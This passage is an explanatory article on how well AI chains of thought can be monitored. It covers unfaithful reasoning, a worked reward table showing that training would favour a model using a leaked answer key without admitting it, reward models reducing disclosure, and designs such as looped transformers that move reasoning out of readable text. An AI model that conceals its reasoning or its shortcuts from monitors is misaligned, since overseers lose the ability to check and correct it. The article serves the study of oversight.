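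Other companies' results are mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind considers the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon legible and informative but harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its tests, though less in more powerful models. Leading developers use different methods and none publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, so nobody can combine their results into a single trend.

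### Rewarding the look of the reasoning

A developer who dislikes what a chain of thought contains could penalise it in training. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.5 for admitting that it used a leaked answer key. In this invented example, the key is always right, and the model is right 60% of the time without it:

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Uses the key and says so | 0.5 |
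| Solves the problem itself | 0.6 |
| Uses the key and doesn't say so | 1.0 |

Davies and Bearman warn that training would favour the last option, so the text would look better while the behaviour stayed the same. Indirect pressure may matter too. Chua and Evans found evidence that training with reward models, which score a model's responses, makes models less likely to describe what influenced them.

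If developers reward only the answer, the reasoning doesn't have to stay in ordinary English, and researchers have seen leading models use words in ways that people find hard to follow. OpenAI recently published plain-language versions of some agents' reasoning next to the originals. Astra's chains of thought also became less informative, even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on them.

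### Reasoning in activations

Some designs reduce the need for a model to reason in words. Normally, a model turns its final vector into a token and discards the rest of the vector's information before starting on the next token. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "chain of continuous thought", in which the model feeds the vector back in as the next input and repeats this several times before writing an answer. This avoids the 17-bit limit, so there is an obvious incentive to do it, but the intermediate steps are lists of numbers rather than words. Davies and Bearman say that no leading model is confirmed to reason this way.

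A looped transformer is a less drastic change, because it still writes tokens but runs some of its layers several times before each one. Ten layers run five times can do as many steps in a row as 50 separate layers, which lets the model solve harder problems without writing out the intermediate steps.

News reports said that Astra has such a design, though OpenAI has not clearly confirmed it. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, examines whether looping could explain Astra's shorter reasoning. According to a Chinese translation, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, his answer is no, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and needs less space to correct them. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable. The translation's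 introduction quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of computation in current leading models, including Astra, is within twice that of GPT-4.

Raschka may be right about the cause, but a model that no longer needs to write down its steps still leaves people with less to read. They would then have to look for those steps in the model's activations, with tools such as the Jacobian lens. OpenAI is already investigating ways to monitor activations as an alternative to reading chains of thought.
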